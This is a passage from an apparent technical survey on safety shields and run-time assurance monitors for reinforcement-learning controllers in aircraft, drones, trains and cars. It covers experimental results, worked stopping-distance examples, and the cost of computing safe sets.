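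Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains why the network needs a monitor. In ordinary aviation software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure whether their tests have run all of the code. These checks reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers that don't correspond to requirements, and almost any test runs all of its code.

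Collins therefore surrounded the network with several different monitors that can switch the aircraft to a safe alternative behaviour. The engineers used formal methods to verify a model of the whole design and to generate some of its critical components. The proof covers how the parts work together, not the network itself. In the demonstration, the system stayed safe even when the network had defects. This design can be used whether or not the network learned by RL, but the monitors need reliable information about the aircraft's position.

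### NASA's drone flights

NASA tested an independent monitor on an eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot. The autopilot was not an RL controller, but Ancel, Moore and colleagues treated it as unverified software in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. In the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, the monitor only recorded what it would have done. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it could command the autopilot.

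The monitor had a fixed response to each danger:

| Danger | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails or the battery runs low | Land immediately | 1 |
| Radio link to the pilot fails | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |

It also estimated the harm if the drone lost control and fell on people below, and could order either kind of landing. If several dangers arose at once, it chose the response with the highest priority.

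In one flight, the monitor twice commanded the drone to hover near buildings, then to fly to an assigned landing place, and then to land immediately. After each intervention, the remote pilot took over and put the drone back on its route. The buildings and crowds were simulated. Ancel and colleagues concede that this was enough to check that the monitor followed its rules, but not to show fully that the rules would work in a real city.

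The flight also shows that fallbacks can be hard to rank. The monitor gave its last order because the drone was above a dense virtual crowd, where a fall would have done the most harm. A controlled landing is better than a fall, but landing among people is also dangerous. In a real city, the monitor would have to compare the two risks and look for clear ground.

The 50-foot rule does not depend on the drone's speed, so it has the same weakness as a car brake that acts at a fixed time before impact. Suppose the drone can slow down at 3 m/s² and the monitor checks the distance twice a second. In the worst case the drone flies on for half a second before it starts to slow, so 50 feet is enough to stop in only at speeds up to about 8 m/s.

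The independent monitor relied on the commercial autopilot for its fallbacks, hovering and landing, so it could not have saved the drone if the autopilot had stopped controlling it. Ancel and colleagues say that a complete system would need a separate, highly trusted controller for this case. During the tests, the remote pilot could cut the connection between the monitor and the autopilot.

### Should an aircraft's controller train with its shield?

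Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, including Hobbs, ran the largest experiment on this question, though not with aircraft. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), they trained 880 controllers in simulation, with and without run-time assurance. An ablation study removes one part of a system at a time to find out what each contributes. The controllers had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

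Hamilton and colleagues ran the study because almost all the improvements claimed in earlier comparisons of safe learning methods disappeared when they tried to repeat those comparisons under equal conditions. Some studies had given the safe method easier starting positions. Others had tuned its settings but not those of the method it was compared with, or had made the ordinary controller continue training after a crash from which no real machine could recover. Hamilton and colleagues therefore used the same conditions for every method and repeated each experiment with ten different random starting values.

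After training, they tested every controller with and without its run-time assurance to see whether the controller had come to depend on it. The table shows one set of results, for controllers trained with PPO and a monitor that switches completely to a fallback. The monitor decides when to switch by simulating the fallback.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
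|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The controllers for docking in two dimensions clearly depended on the monitor, but those for the pendulum did not. A penalty for interventions made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Chance also mattered a lot, as controllers that differed only in their random starting values could end up dependent or independent.

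Even with the monitor on, docking often failed, possibly because the monitor enforced a slightly different rule from the one that defined success. A docking counted as a crash if the spacecraft was moving faster than 0.2 m/s within 20 metres of its target. But the monitor's speed limit was 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for every metre of distance from the target, or about 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, so a spacecraft could obey the monitor and still be counted as having crashed.

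Across all the experiments, the most reliable way to train a good controller was to penalise violations without using run-time assurance. Similarly, in the motorway experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a shield worked just as well when it was added after training. If training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using run-time assurance and penalising each intervention. These results don't show that penalties can replace the shield in flight, because success in 100 simulated trials doesn't guarantee safety.

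The best monitor for training also differs from the best one for flying. Controllers learned most reliably with a monitor that used a precomputed safe set and switched to the fallback only at the last moment. Filters that make small, early corrections give a smoother flight, but they kept the learner away from the edge of the safe set, so its experience was less varied. An engineer could train a controller with the last-moment monitor and fly it with one of these filters.

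*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a result that favours training with a shield. A simulated drone learned both what command to give and how long to wait before the next one. Removing both the shield and the penalty for interventions reduced the average interval between commands from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and raised one measure of how far the drone strayed from its target state from 2.33 to 6.99. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from training with the shield, because the penalty may also have contributed and the shielded controller could still rely on its shield after training.

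### Keeping aircraft apart

Have Leash's filter is a shield for the distance between two aircraft meant to fly close together, whereas the aim in ordinary air traffic is usually to keep aircraft far apart. Razzaghi and colleagues describe how an RL system could learn from past traffic and advise air traffic controllers on separation. The controllers would review the advice, which gives some protection, but when busy they may not have time to check every suggestion.

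As on the road, a shield that keeps aircraft apart has to assume something about what others will do. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 100 m/s each, both can turn with the 1.8-kilometre radius calculated earlier, and they should pass 500 metres apart sideways. If only the shielded aircraft turns, it has to start when they are about 2.6 kilometres apart. If both turn away from each other, they can start at 1.8 kilometres. But if the other aircraft turns towards the same side, the shielded one may gain no sideways distance.

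ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, stores its decisions in a large table of numbers. A neural network can represent the same logic, but simulations cannot prove that it is right in every encounter. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, instead calculates bounds on the network's output and finds every way that an encounter could end. This method can prove that networks recommending turns, and others recommending climbs and descents, are safe if the aircraft's movements stay within certain limits. When Julian relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe, so the network had to change, for example by giving alerts more readily.

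This proof covers the network itself, so the network needs no shield if the proof's assumptions hold. The method suits a network with a narrow task, such as advising on one encounter. Proving the same for a controller that flies a whole journey would be much harder, because the proof would have to cover far more situations.

Collision-avoidance software of this kind has also controlled a helicopter in flight. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on tests of a version called ACAS Xr, which NASA completed with Sikorsky and DARPA in October 2023 using two helicopters with crews aboard. According to the magazine Aerospace America, an additional program let the software take control of one of them, a Sikorsky S-76, at the right moment. More recently, Reliable Robotics tested ACAS X around airports with remote pilots and simulated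 traffic, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026). None of these tests included a learned controller, so they are evidence only about the software that would protect one.

### When RL is the recovery system

Sevgili and colleagues at Turkish Aerospace reverse the usual arrangement by making the RL controller the fallback. In their design for the Hurjet, a jet trainer, a human flies and the RL controller performs the recovery, for which Auto GCAS uses a fixed manoeuvre. A learned fallback could be less conservative because it could choose to turn, for example, in a valley where rolling level and pulling up may fail.

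The controller receives the aircraft's own measurements and distances to the terrain ahead, which a program calculates from a digital map. The best version uses a 16-by-16 grid of distances. A version with only the distance straight ahead failed to find good escape routes because it could detect the obstacle but not the open space beside it. The controller moves the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the elevator, which changes its pitch.

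The reward prioritizes avoiding the ground. If the program finds terrain on the aircraft's path within the next 10 seconds, the controller earns nothing for level flight until the path is clear. A collision subtracts 250 points, as many as a perfect performance earns. Like any penalty, this discourages crashes but does not rule them out.

Sevgili and colleagues conclude that AI makes the system more stable and reliable. They support this with graphs of simulated recoveries and the approval of experts employed by the company. They give no success rate or numerical comparison with the fixed manoeuvre, so the claim remains unproven.

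A success rate would also need carefully chosen starting positions. The training cases put the ground between 750 and 2,000 metres ahead, with dives of up to 90 degrees. At 200 m/s and 5 g, the full pull-up equation gives a height loss of about 900 metres from a vertical dive, so no controller could recover from one that starts at 750 metres. To judge the RL controller fairly, the team would have to calculate which starting positions are in the safe set and count only the failures that a better controller could have avoided.

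The design also removes the trusted part of run-time assurance. Auto GCAS can override a pilot because its recovery is simple enough to predict and test thoroughly. If an RL controller performs the recovery, engineers would need to verify that controller or add another shield. They could keep the fixed pull-up as the final fallback and let the RL controller act only while that pull-up would still clear the ground. But this would rule out some of the escapes that make a learned recovery attractive, such as a turn along a valley too narrow for the pull-up.

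## What happens when the shield's model is wrong?

A shield that overestimates braking power can approve a command that causes an accident. Suppose the train from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s with 208.04 metres left, and its controller requests one more cycle of acceleration. The shield assumes that full braking slows the train at 1 m/s². It allows the command because the train would then be travelling at 20.2 m/s with 204.02 metres left, exactly the distance it would need to stop. But if slippery rails limit braking to 0.8 m/s², the train needs 20.2²/1.6, or about 255 metres. It passes the stopping point at 9 m/s (32 km/h) and stops 51 metres beyond it.

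The proof is still correct, but it applies to a train with better brakes. A program could detect the error during full braking, when the train's position plus the remaining braking distance predicted by the model should stay constant. Here the sum grows by 20 centimetres for every metre travelled. But by then the shield can't brake any harder. The model must therefore allow for weak brakes from the start, or the shield must detect them before full braking is needed.

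### Which errors matter most

Some errors are in the model's physics. If a train's brakes supply a fixed force and the train is 25% heavier than the model assumes, it brakes at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, just as on the slippery rails. On roads, poor tyre grip can reduce braking much more. In the earlier following-distance example, the rear car braked at 4 m/s² and needed a gap of 79 metres. If worn tyres limit it to 2 m/s² while the front car still brakes at 8, it needs 199 metres. If snow limits both cars to 2 m/s², 31 metres is enough, because the front car also takes longer to stop. But the rear car needs 256 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle on the same snow.

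Wind can carry an aircraft's whole fallback manoeuvre downwind. If the aeroplane in the earlier turning example holds its 30-degree bank in a 15 m/s wind, it drifts about 1.7 kilometres on each lap, almost the radius of its circle. A jet with enough lift to pull 5 g at its expected weight can pull only about 4.2 g if it is 20% heavier. It then loses 173 metres of height, instead of 137, when pulling out of the 30-degree dive described earlier.

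The model can also be wrong about how people behave, such as when a driver ahead brakes harder than the rule allows for. Even when it is right about physics and people, the sensors can place a car in the wrong lane or miss a pedestrian on a crossing.

On roads, errors about people and perception probably matter most. Engineers can measure how well a car brakes on a test track, but no test can establish the worst another driver might do. In the air, errors about physics matter more, because fallbacks last longer and wind affects the aircraft throughout. The F-16 that exceeded its load limits and the alpine drone that drifted off its path both involved such errors. A drone flying low over a city may face all three kinds of error. This ranking is a judgement, since none of the experiments described so far compared the three directly.

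### Building in a margin

The simplest fix is to put the worst plausible value into the model. A train shield that assumes a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² begins braking about 51 metres earlier and stops in time on the slippery rails. The guarantee is as strong as before, as long as the real value stays within the assumed range. Kochdumper and colleagues set the error limits for their model car this way, but a later run could still exceed them.

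The drawback is that the vehicle must always drive as if conditions were at their worst. Halving the assumed braking rate doubles the stopping distance, so a shield that assumed 0.4 m/s² would need 510 metres. Feng and colleagues simulate a more extreme case, in which a train can brake at 4 m/s² but the track's unknown slope might reduce that by up to 3 m/s². A fixed shield must therefore assume only 1 m/s² and allow 450 metres for a stop from 30 m/s, while the same brakes would need about 113 metres on level track.

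### Tightening the margin during the journey

Feng and colleagues use an adaptive shield, which starts with cautious limits and tightens them as measurements arrive. In one design, the train's real acceleration is *θu* + *φ*, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and *θ* and *φ* are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower limit on *θ* and an upper limit on *φ*, and relies only on the braking that these limits guarantee.

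Suppose *φ* is zero, full braking commands 1 m/s², and the engineer initially knows only that *θ* is at least 0.5. The shield allows 400 metres for a stop from 20 m/s. Once measurements show that *θ* is at least 0.75, the shield allows 267 metres. If *θ* is actually 0.8, the train needs 250 metres.

#### From noisy readings to a proved limit

Another design handles the unknown slope. Gravity adds an acceleration *f*(*x*) at position *x*, positive when the track runs downhill. The engineer supplies two facts: *f* never exceeds a limit *F*, and it changes by at most *k* per metre. The train takes noisy readings of *f* as it travels, and the shield turns them into an upper limit:

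1. A reading *w*<sub>i</sub> at position *x*<sub>i</sub> equals the true value there, apart from random noise. Between *x*<sub>i</sub> and the train's current position *x*, the slope's effect can have risen by at most *k*|*x* − *x*<sub>i</sub>|. The sum *w*<sub>i</sub> + *k*|*x* − *x*<sub>i</sub>| is therefore an upper limit on *f*(*x*), apart from the noise.
2. The shield averages these sums over *n* readings, which partly cancels the noise, and adds an allowance for the rest. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, the allowance is *zσ*/√*n*, where *z* depends on the accepted probability of error, *ε*. For *ε* = 10⁻⁷, *z* is 5.2.
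3. If the result is lower than the existing limit, the shield adopts it and recalculates the braking distance.

For example, a train might be travelling at 30 m/s with brakes that supply 4 m/s², a limit *F* of 2.5 m/s² and a *k* of 0.002 m/s² per metre. Based on *F* alone, the guaranteed braking is 1.5 m/s², so the shield must allow 300 metres for the train to stop. If readings show that the slope adds at most 0.1 m/s² at the train's current position, this can rise by at most 0.6 m/s² over the next 300 metres, to 0.7 m/s². The train can therefore brake at 3.3 m/s² or more and stop within 136 metres.

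The best number of readings depends on the track and the sensor. With a noise level of 1 m/s², the allowance for a single reading is 5.2 m/s², which is too large to be useful when *F* is only 2.5. Averaging 20 readings reduces it to about 1.2. With a precise sensor on an uneven track, averaging can do harm, because old readings come from places where the slope was different. With the *k* above, a reading from 300 metres back adds 0.6 m/s² to the limit.

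Feng and colleagues let the learning controller decide when to average and how much risk of error to accept each time. Each update uses part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineer tolerates. When the budget runs out, the limits stop tightening, but the shield keeps using the last ones. They prove that the whole run, however long, stays safe with probability at least one minus the budget.

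The controller must choose its readings without looking at their values. Otherwise it could take 20 readings and keep the most favourable. A single reading has a 5% chance of being too low by more than 1.64 standard deviations, but 20 readings have a 64% chance of including at least one that low. For a similar reason, the shield never uses the same reading in two control cycles.

#### Four case studies

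Feng and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions. The table gives the average return (total reward per attempt) after training. The fixed shield uses only the initial limits. Neither shielded controller crashed in training or testing, so the last column covers only the unshielded one.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
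|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one unknown slope | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft meeting an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

In the first task, the train starts 1,000 metres from a station at 30 m/s and must stop within the last 100 metres. It earns 10 points for stopping there and loses 0.05 points for every second of the journey. If every journey succeeded, a return of 7.0 means a journey of about 60 seconds, and 5.5 means about 90. The unshielded train took roughly 35 seconds but sometimes overshot, even after training.

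The size of this gain depends on how pessimistic the initial limit is, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was very conservative compared with the actual slope. The published dimensions may also contain a unit error, because a hill 22 centimetres high would hardly affect a train.

On varied tracks, the controller had to learn when to use its readings. With the precise sensor, a fixed rule of averaging at every step scored 9.6, and averaging every 20 steps scored 8.5. With the noisy sensor, averaging at every step scored 6.4, and averaging every 20 steps scored 8.7. The learned rule scored 9.1 with either sensor. It beat both fixed rules with the noisy sensor but fell slightly short of averaging at every step with the precise one.

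The robot has to find a bridge by using a lamp that reveals it only from within 5 metres. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. With the fixed shield, it never crossed because it could not work out where the bridge was. Its return of −5.0 is the penalty for using up all 50 steps.

In the aircraft task, the shield's model may be wrong about how another aircraft will behave. The shield must ensure enough vertical separation between two aircraft that will pass each other in 40 seconds. One of them, the intruder, may follow the rules of a collision-avoidance system and never accelerate towards the other's altitude, or it may do anything within its physical limits. The shield assumes the intruder could do anything within those limits until it has evidence of cooperation, which can come from a radio exchange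 and from the intruder's path. Each source wrongly identifies an intruder as cooperative once in 10,000 cases.

One source is not enough for a safety budget of 10⁻⁷ per encounter, but two independent sources together have an error rate of 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget. Using both raised the return from 4.5 to 6.6, because the aircraft could avoid some drastic manoeuvres. However, Feng and colleagues assumed independence for simplicity. If an intruder that sends a misleading radio reply also tends to fly a misleading path at first, the true error rate could be close to 10⁻⁴.

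The size of the budget also matters. With the noisy train sensor, a budget of 10% per journey led to 124 crashes in training, more than without a shield. This is consistent with the theorem, which permits failures at that rate. Budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less produced no crashes.

#### What an adaptive shield still assumes

The simulators obeyed the shield's assumptions, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the method works when those assumptions hold. They require that the real slope never changes faster than *k*, that the noise follows the stated distribution, and that the initial limits are correct. An expert must also prove that the shield is sound. The four case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. An experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

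The form of the model matters too. If a train brakes weakly because it is heavy, every braking command has a proportionally smaller effect, so gentle braking reveals the problem. But slippery rails may let the train brake normally up to 0.8 m/s² and no harder. Gentle braking would then suggest that *θ* is 1, and the shield would fail as it did in the opening example. To discover the limit, the train would have to brake hard or measure the grip in some other way.

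Cars have the same problem, and their grip can also change suddenly. The slope design works because a track's gradient changes gradually, so a reading stays useful for some distance. But a patch of ice can begin within a metre. If *k* were large enough to allow for this, earlier readings would be almost useless, and the shield would have to return to its worst-case margin.

### Learning probabilities from samples

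The adaptive shields above keep limits on physical quantities, but a probabilistic shield needs the probability of each outcome, such as a gust, and usually has to estimate it from limited observations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield then calculates the risk using the most dangerous probabilities in those ranges.

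In the delivery drone example from the first section, flying north from cell 3A had a true risk of 0.7% when the gust probability was 5%, so a shield with a 5% threshold allowed it. Suppose the shield has to estimate the gust probability, which is the same in every cell, and uses a 95% confidence range.

| Observations | Gusts seen | Range for the gust probability | Highest risk of flying north |
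|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1% to 24.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 1.2% |

After 20 observations, the robust shield blocks a move that is safe enough, but after 100 it allows the move. A shield that used only the observed frequency could make the opposite mistake. There is a 36% chance that 20 observations include no gusts, and such a shield would then treat gusts as impossible.

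The design also limits the total risk, which the simple threshold described earlier does not. At each step, the controller divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states, and the shield checks that the worst-case average of these shares does not exceed what is left. In Heck and colleagues' example of two roads with fatal exits, the controller would have to reserve the whole risk for one road before the coin toss. The shield would then have the information it lacked in that example. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every controller that follows the budget is safe under all the probabilities in the ranges and that, under certain conditions, the shield does not rule out any safe strategy that would earn significantly more reward than those it allows.

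#### Outcomes that nobody has seen

No amount of data can prove that an unseen outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. On a road, that minimum could be no higher than the probability of the rarest dangerous thing a pedestrian might do. An outcome with a probability of one in a million has a 5% chance of never appearing in about three million observations, and the method needs observations for each action in each state.

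A car cannot collect such data by repeatedly driving into danger, so most of it would have to come from a simulator. The confidence ranges would then describe the simulator. They account for the error from having too few samples, but not for differences between how simulated and real pedestrians behave.

The experiments used a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a version of the video game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built on observed frequencies earned high rewards but often missed the required safety level when samples were few. The robust shields met that level throughout but earned low rewards when data was scarce, and in one Pacman test the ranges were at first too wide to construct any shield. Each safety figure came from only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a high safety level precisely, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.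 The ranges were set at 95% confidence for the whole model, so there is up to a 5% chance that the guarantee does not apply. Driving or flying would require much higher confidence and therefore more data.

### Learning the shield itself

Some shields don't need a model from the engineer. The shield in *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a neural network, called a cost critic, to estimate the lowest future cost that each action can lead to. Cost is a numerical measure of unsafe behaviour. A second network, the backup controller, learns to keep that cost low.

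ProSh adjusts how often it uses the main controller's action. Suppose the budget for future cost is 10, and the expected future cost is 14 for the main controller's action and 4 for the backup action. If we ignore the lower weight that the method gives to later costs, the shield uses the backup action 40% of the time, because 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.

This guarantee is much weaker than the train shield's. It limits only the average cost, so a vehicle could stay within a budget of 10 with no cost on 99 journeys and a cost of 1,000 on the hundredth. It also depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is Δ and each step's cost counts *γ* times as much as the previous step's, the average cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.99 and a budget of 10, an error of 0.05 could let the average cost reach 20. Engineers cannot measure the critic's error directly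 because they do not know the true lowest cost. The error may be largest in dangerous situations that the critic has rarely encountered.

ProSh was tested on six simulated robot tasks. It kept costs within the limit on the two speed tasks and, after a short initial period, on the two that involved driving in circles. On the tasks where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, average costs stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. The only method that was always safe on those tasks earned almost no reward. The limits were 5 or 10 units of cost, so staying within them did not rule out violations.

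*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also trains a backup controller, but it limits the probability of a violation instead of the average cost. The shield allows an action if the backup controller could still keep the risk below a threshold afterwards. This resembles the F-16 filter's test of its half-turn, except that the fallback is learned. Of RECREG's three versions, one uses known probabilities, one estimates them by counting outcomes, and one learns the risk directly.

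When the probabilities are known, the guarantee applies from the start of training. The counting version needs a number of visits to every combination of state and action that grows in proportion to

(*H*/*ε*′)² · |*S*| · log(|*A*||*S*|/*δ*),

where *H* is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, *ε*′ the accepted error in the risk, |*S*| and |*A*| the numbers of states and actions, and *δ* the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For 20 steps, an error of 1% and 1,000 states, the first two factors alone come to 4 billion. The method may work with far less data than the proof requires. But some of those visits involve dangerous actions in dangerous states, so the guarantee cannot protect the vehicle while it is collecting them. The version that learns the risk directly has a guarantee only once its estimates have converged.

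All three versions assume that the consequences of an unsafe action appear within *H* steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle and is certain to hit it within a limited time. The assumption is reasonable if *H* is large enough, but a car that looks only 0.8 seconds ahead would violate it, as in the earlier example of an obstacle 17 metres away.

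In small simulated environments, RECREG met its safety target in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger environments. For tasks with camera-like images, Goodall and Belardinelli combined it with DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict what will happen next. In the submarine game Seaquest, the combination scored higher than the other methods and rarely broke the rules. One of the two rules was an easy test, because following it was also good play and even an unshielded player seldom broke it. When the model is learned, the safety guarantee still depends on its predictions being accurate enough.

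Learned shields can reduce violations where nobody can write down a model. But in a car or aircraft, a learned shield, like the Hurjet's learned recovery, replaces the trusted component with another neural network that needs checking.

### Objects that the sensors miss

None of these repairs helps if a pedestrian is missing from the shield's data. The shield checks each action against a list of objects and free spaces. If the camera software reports an empty crossing, driving on passes every check, so the shield allows it. The shield can handle a small error in an object's position by enlarging the object by the size of the error, but it can't do this for an object that isn't on the list.

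A shield can account for road users hidden from view, as the later version of SPOT does. This makes the car slow down near a parked lorry, but it does not help if the software wrongly reports a visible area as empty.

A probabilistic shield can account for missed detections if their rate has been measured. Suppose there is a pedestrian at 5% of crossings, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians. When it reports an empty crossing, the chance that someone is there is about 0.05%. If fog raises the miss rate to 20%, the chance is about 1%. If the shield treated every missed pedestrian as a collision and allowed a collision risk of up to 0.1%, it would let the car continue in clear weather but slow it down in fog. It still could not locate the pedestrian, and it would need reliable miss rates for both kinds of weather. A second sensor helps most if it fails in different conditions. A camera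 and a radar that each miss 1% of pedestrians would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent, but the same heavy rain might affect both.

Confidence bounds do the same for errors in position. Suppose a network uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line, and in tests 99% of its errors are no larger than 1.5 metres. If the edge of the taxiway is 10 metres from the centre line, the shield can keep the estimated distance below 8.5 metres. At 10 images a second, a five-minute taxi produces 3,000 images, and about 30 will have larger errors. Scattered errors may do little harm, because the aircraft moves only slightly between images, but glare could spoil 30 images in a row and give the shield a false position for three seconds. The 99% figure also applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so an airport with faded markings or snow would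 need new measurements.

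## Can a shield decide fast enough?

Before the journey, a program calculates the safe set, which may take hours, and the vehicle then has to store the result. During the journey, the shield has to check each action within the control cycle. If it has a stored table of safe actions, this check takes almost no time, because the shield only reads one entry. But the table may be too large to calculate or store.

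### How the number of states grows

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The table below assumes 100 values per variable and one byte of storage per state to record which actions are safe.

| Situation | Variables | States | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train approaching a stopping point | Position, speed | 10⁴ | 10 kilobytes |
| Car following another car | Gap, two speeds | 10⁶ | 1 megabyte |
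| Two vehicles moving freely on a surface | Two coordinates, speed and heading for each | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 terabytes |

Könighofer and colleagues consider billions of states manageable, which is enough for the first two situations. The third has ten million times as many states as a model with one billion. At ten million states a second, a program would go through the car-following states in 0.1 seconds but would need about 32 years for the two-vehicle states.

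Even for a train, 100 values per variable can be too few. The train in the earlier example brakes at 1 m/s², so it slows by 0.2 m/s in a control cycle of 0.2 seconds. Suppose the grid puts all speeds from 20 to 21 m/s in one cell. A train in this cell may still be there after a cycle of braking. The calculation uses the worst case in every cycle, and in that case the braking train never slows down. To avoid this, the speed cells must be no wider than 0.2 m/s.

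Errors in position also add up. In each cycle, the calculation may move the train up to one cell too far. Braking from 20 m/s takes 100 cycles, so cells one metre long could lengthen a calculated stopping distance of 200 metres by up to 100 metres. Cells of 10 centimetres limit this error to about 10 metres, but a kilometre of track then has 10,000 cells. With 100 speed cells, the model of the train has a million states instead of 10,000.

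Halving the width of every grid cell multiplies the number of states by 4 for the train and by 256 for the two vehicles, so engineers look for ways to avoid a fine grid.

### Making the calculation smaller

The braking rule for trains needs only a formula proved beforehand, not a grid. But as with RSS, each kind of situation needs its own formula and proof.

#### Simulating instead of proving

To calculate a shield on a grid, a program must know which cells each action can lead to. This is hard to calculate exactly when the movement is complicated. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) estimate it by simulation. Their program picks evenly spaced points in each cell, simulates one control cycle from each point, and records the cells where the simulations end.

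One test of the method used a bouncing ball that a controller must keep in motion by hitting it. With 3.6 million cells and 16 points in each, the calculation took 19 minutes on an AMD Ryzen 7 5700X processor. A rigorous method took 41 hours. With a coarser time step, the rigorous method still took more than 24 hours and did not find a shield that was safe from the start.

The same program calculated a shield for a car that follows another as closely as possible. Either car could accelerate, brake or keep its speed. With the fewest simulation points, a grid of about 190,000 cells was too coarse to find a safe strategy. With 1.5 million cells, the calculation took 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of points. This is short enough to repeat whenever engineers change the car's brakes or weight in the model.

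This method cannot prove that a shield is safe, because a simulation can miss a dangerous outcome that starts between two of the chosen points. In another test, on a voltage converter, Brorholt and colleagues obtained a shield using two points per dimension on a coarse grid. With three or four points, the calculation showed that no safe strategy existed on that grid. The two-point shield still passed its safety test, probably because the coarse grid made it cautious enough to offset the missed outcomes, but that offset is not guaranteed.

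The safety tests used a controller that chose actions at random, which challenges a shield more than a well-trained controller does. For the car-following shield, the estimated probability of a safe run was between 99.9995% and 100%, with 99% confidence. That range still allows up to five failures per million runs, so it is far too wide to confirm a target such as one fatal accident per billion hours.

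A table also helps during training, because looking up an action barely slows the learner. In the car-following test, the controller trained with the shield had a 39% lower cost than one given the shield after training. In the motorway experiments, adding the shield after training was the better choice, partly because that shield was much slower to consult.

#### Choosing better coordinates

A coarse grid can work if its cells match the way the vehicle moves. For the train, an engineer could replace the position *x* with the point where the train would stop under full braking,

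*q* = *x* + *v*²/(2*B*).

This value stays constant while the train brakes, so the calculation no longer moves the train forward by mistake in each cycle. The cells for *q* can be several metres wide, but the train then brakes a few metres early.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in three case studies and reports that it speeds up the calculation by several orders of magnitude. For the bouncing ball, the transformation replaces height with mechanical energy, which stays the same while the ball is in the air. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which presents a tool for calculating compact shields, gives an example with this transformation. The calculation took 5 seconds and produced 1,300 cells, which the tool reduced to 79 regions. The earlier grids for the ball had at least 900,000 cells.

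The engineer has to find suitable coordinates, which usually requires knowledge of the physics. Braking and free flight each have a quantity that stays constant, but a car in traffic may not have one, because other drivers can change speed at any time. But Brorholt and Høeg-Petersen's team constructed one of their three transformations without such knowledge, so a useful transformation may exist even where the physics does not suggest one.

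#### Splitting the problem

With ten other cars nearby, a car's shield could check the car-following table once for each and apply the strictest result, as RSS does with its formulas. A single table for all eleven cars would have 21 variables and 10⁴² states if each neighbour added a gap and a speed.

This works only if the answers are compatible, which is partly why RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier probabilistic shield for a game with four opponents. The shield's designers calculated the risk from one opponent, which took about 6 hours on a notebook computer, and combined the results for all four during the game. Adding the risks this way can understate the danger, because the best escape from one opponent may lead towards another.

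### Calculating during the journey

Most of the states in a huge table never occur on a given journey, so an online shield analyses only those the vehicle could reach soon. Könighofer and colleagues tested one in a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which each snake collects apples and must not run into itself or the other snake.

A snake can choose a new direction only at a crossing. While it moves along a corridor, the program lists where the other snake could be when the first snake reaches the next crossing, and how likely each position is. It then calculates the collision risk of each available direction over a fixed number of further steps, so the result is ready when the snake arrives. If the other snake chooses a direction in the meantime, the program can update the calculation.

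The experiments measured 200 calculations for each horizon on ordinary computers with Intel Core i7-4700MQ and i5-6600 processors. Up to 17 steps ahead, even the slowest calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest calculations took minutes. Longer snakes, which greatly increase the total number of states, made little difference to these times.

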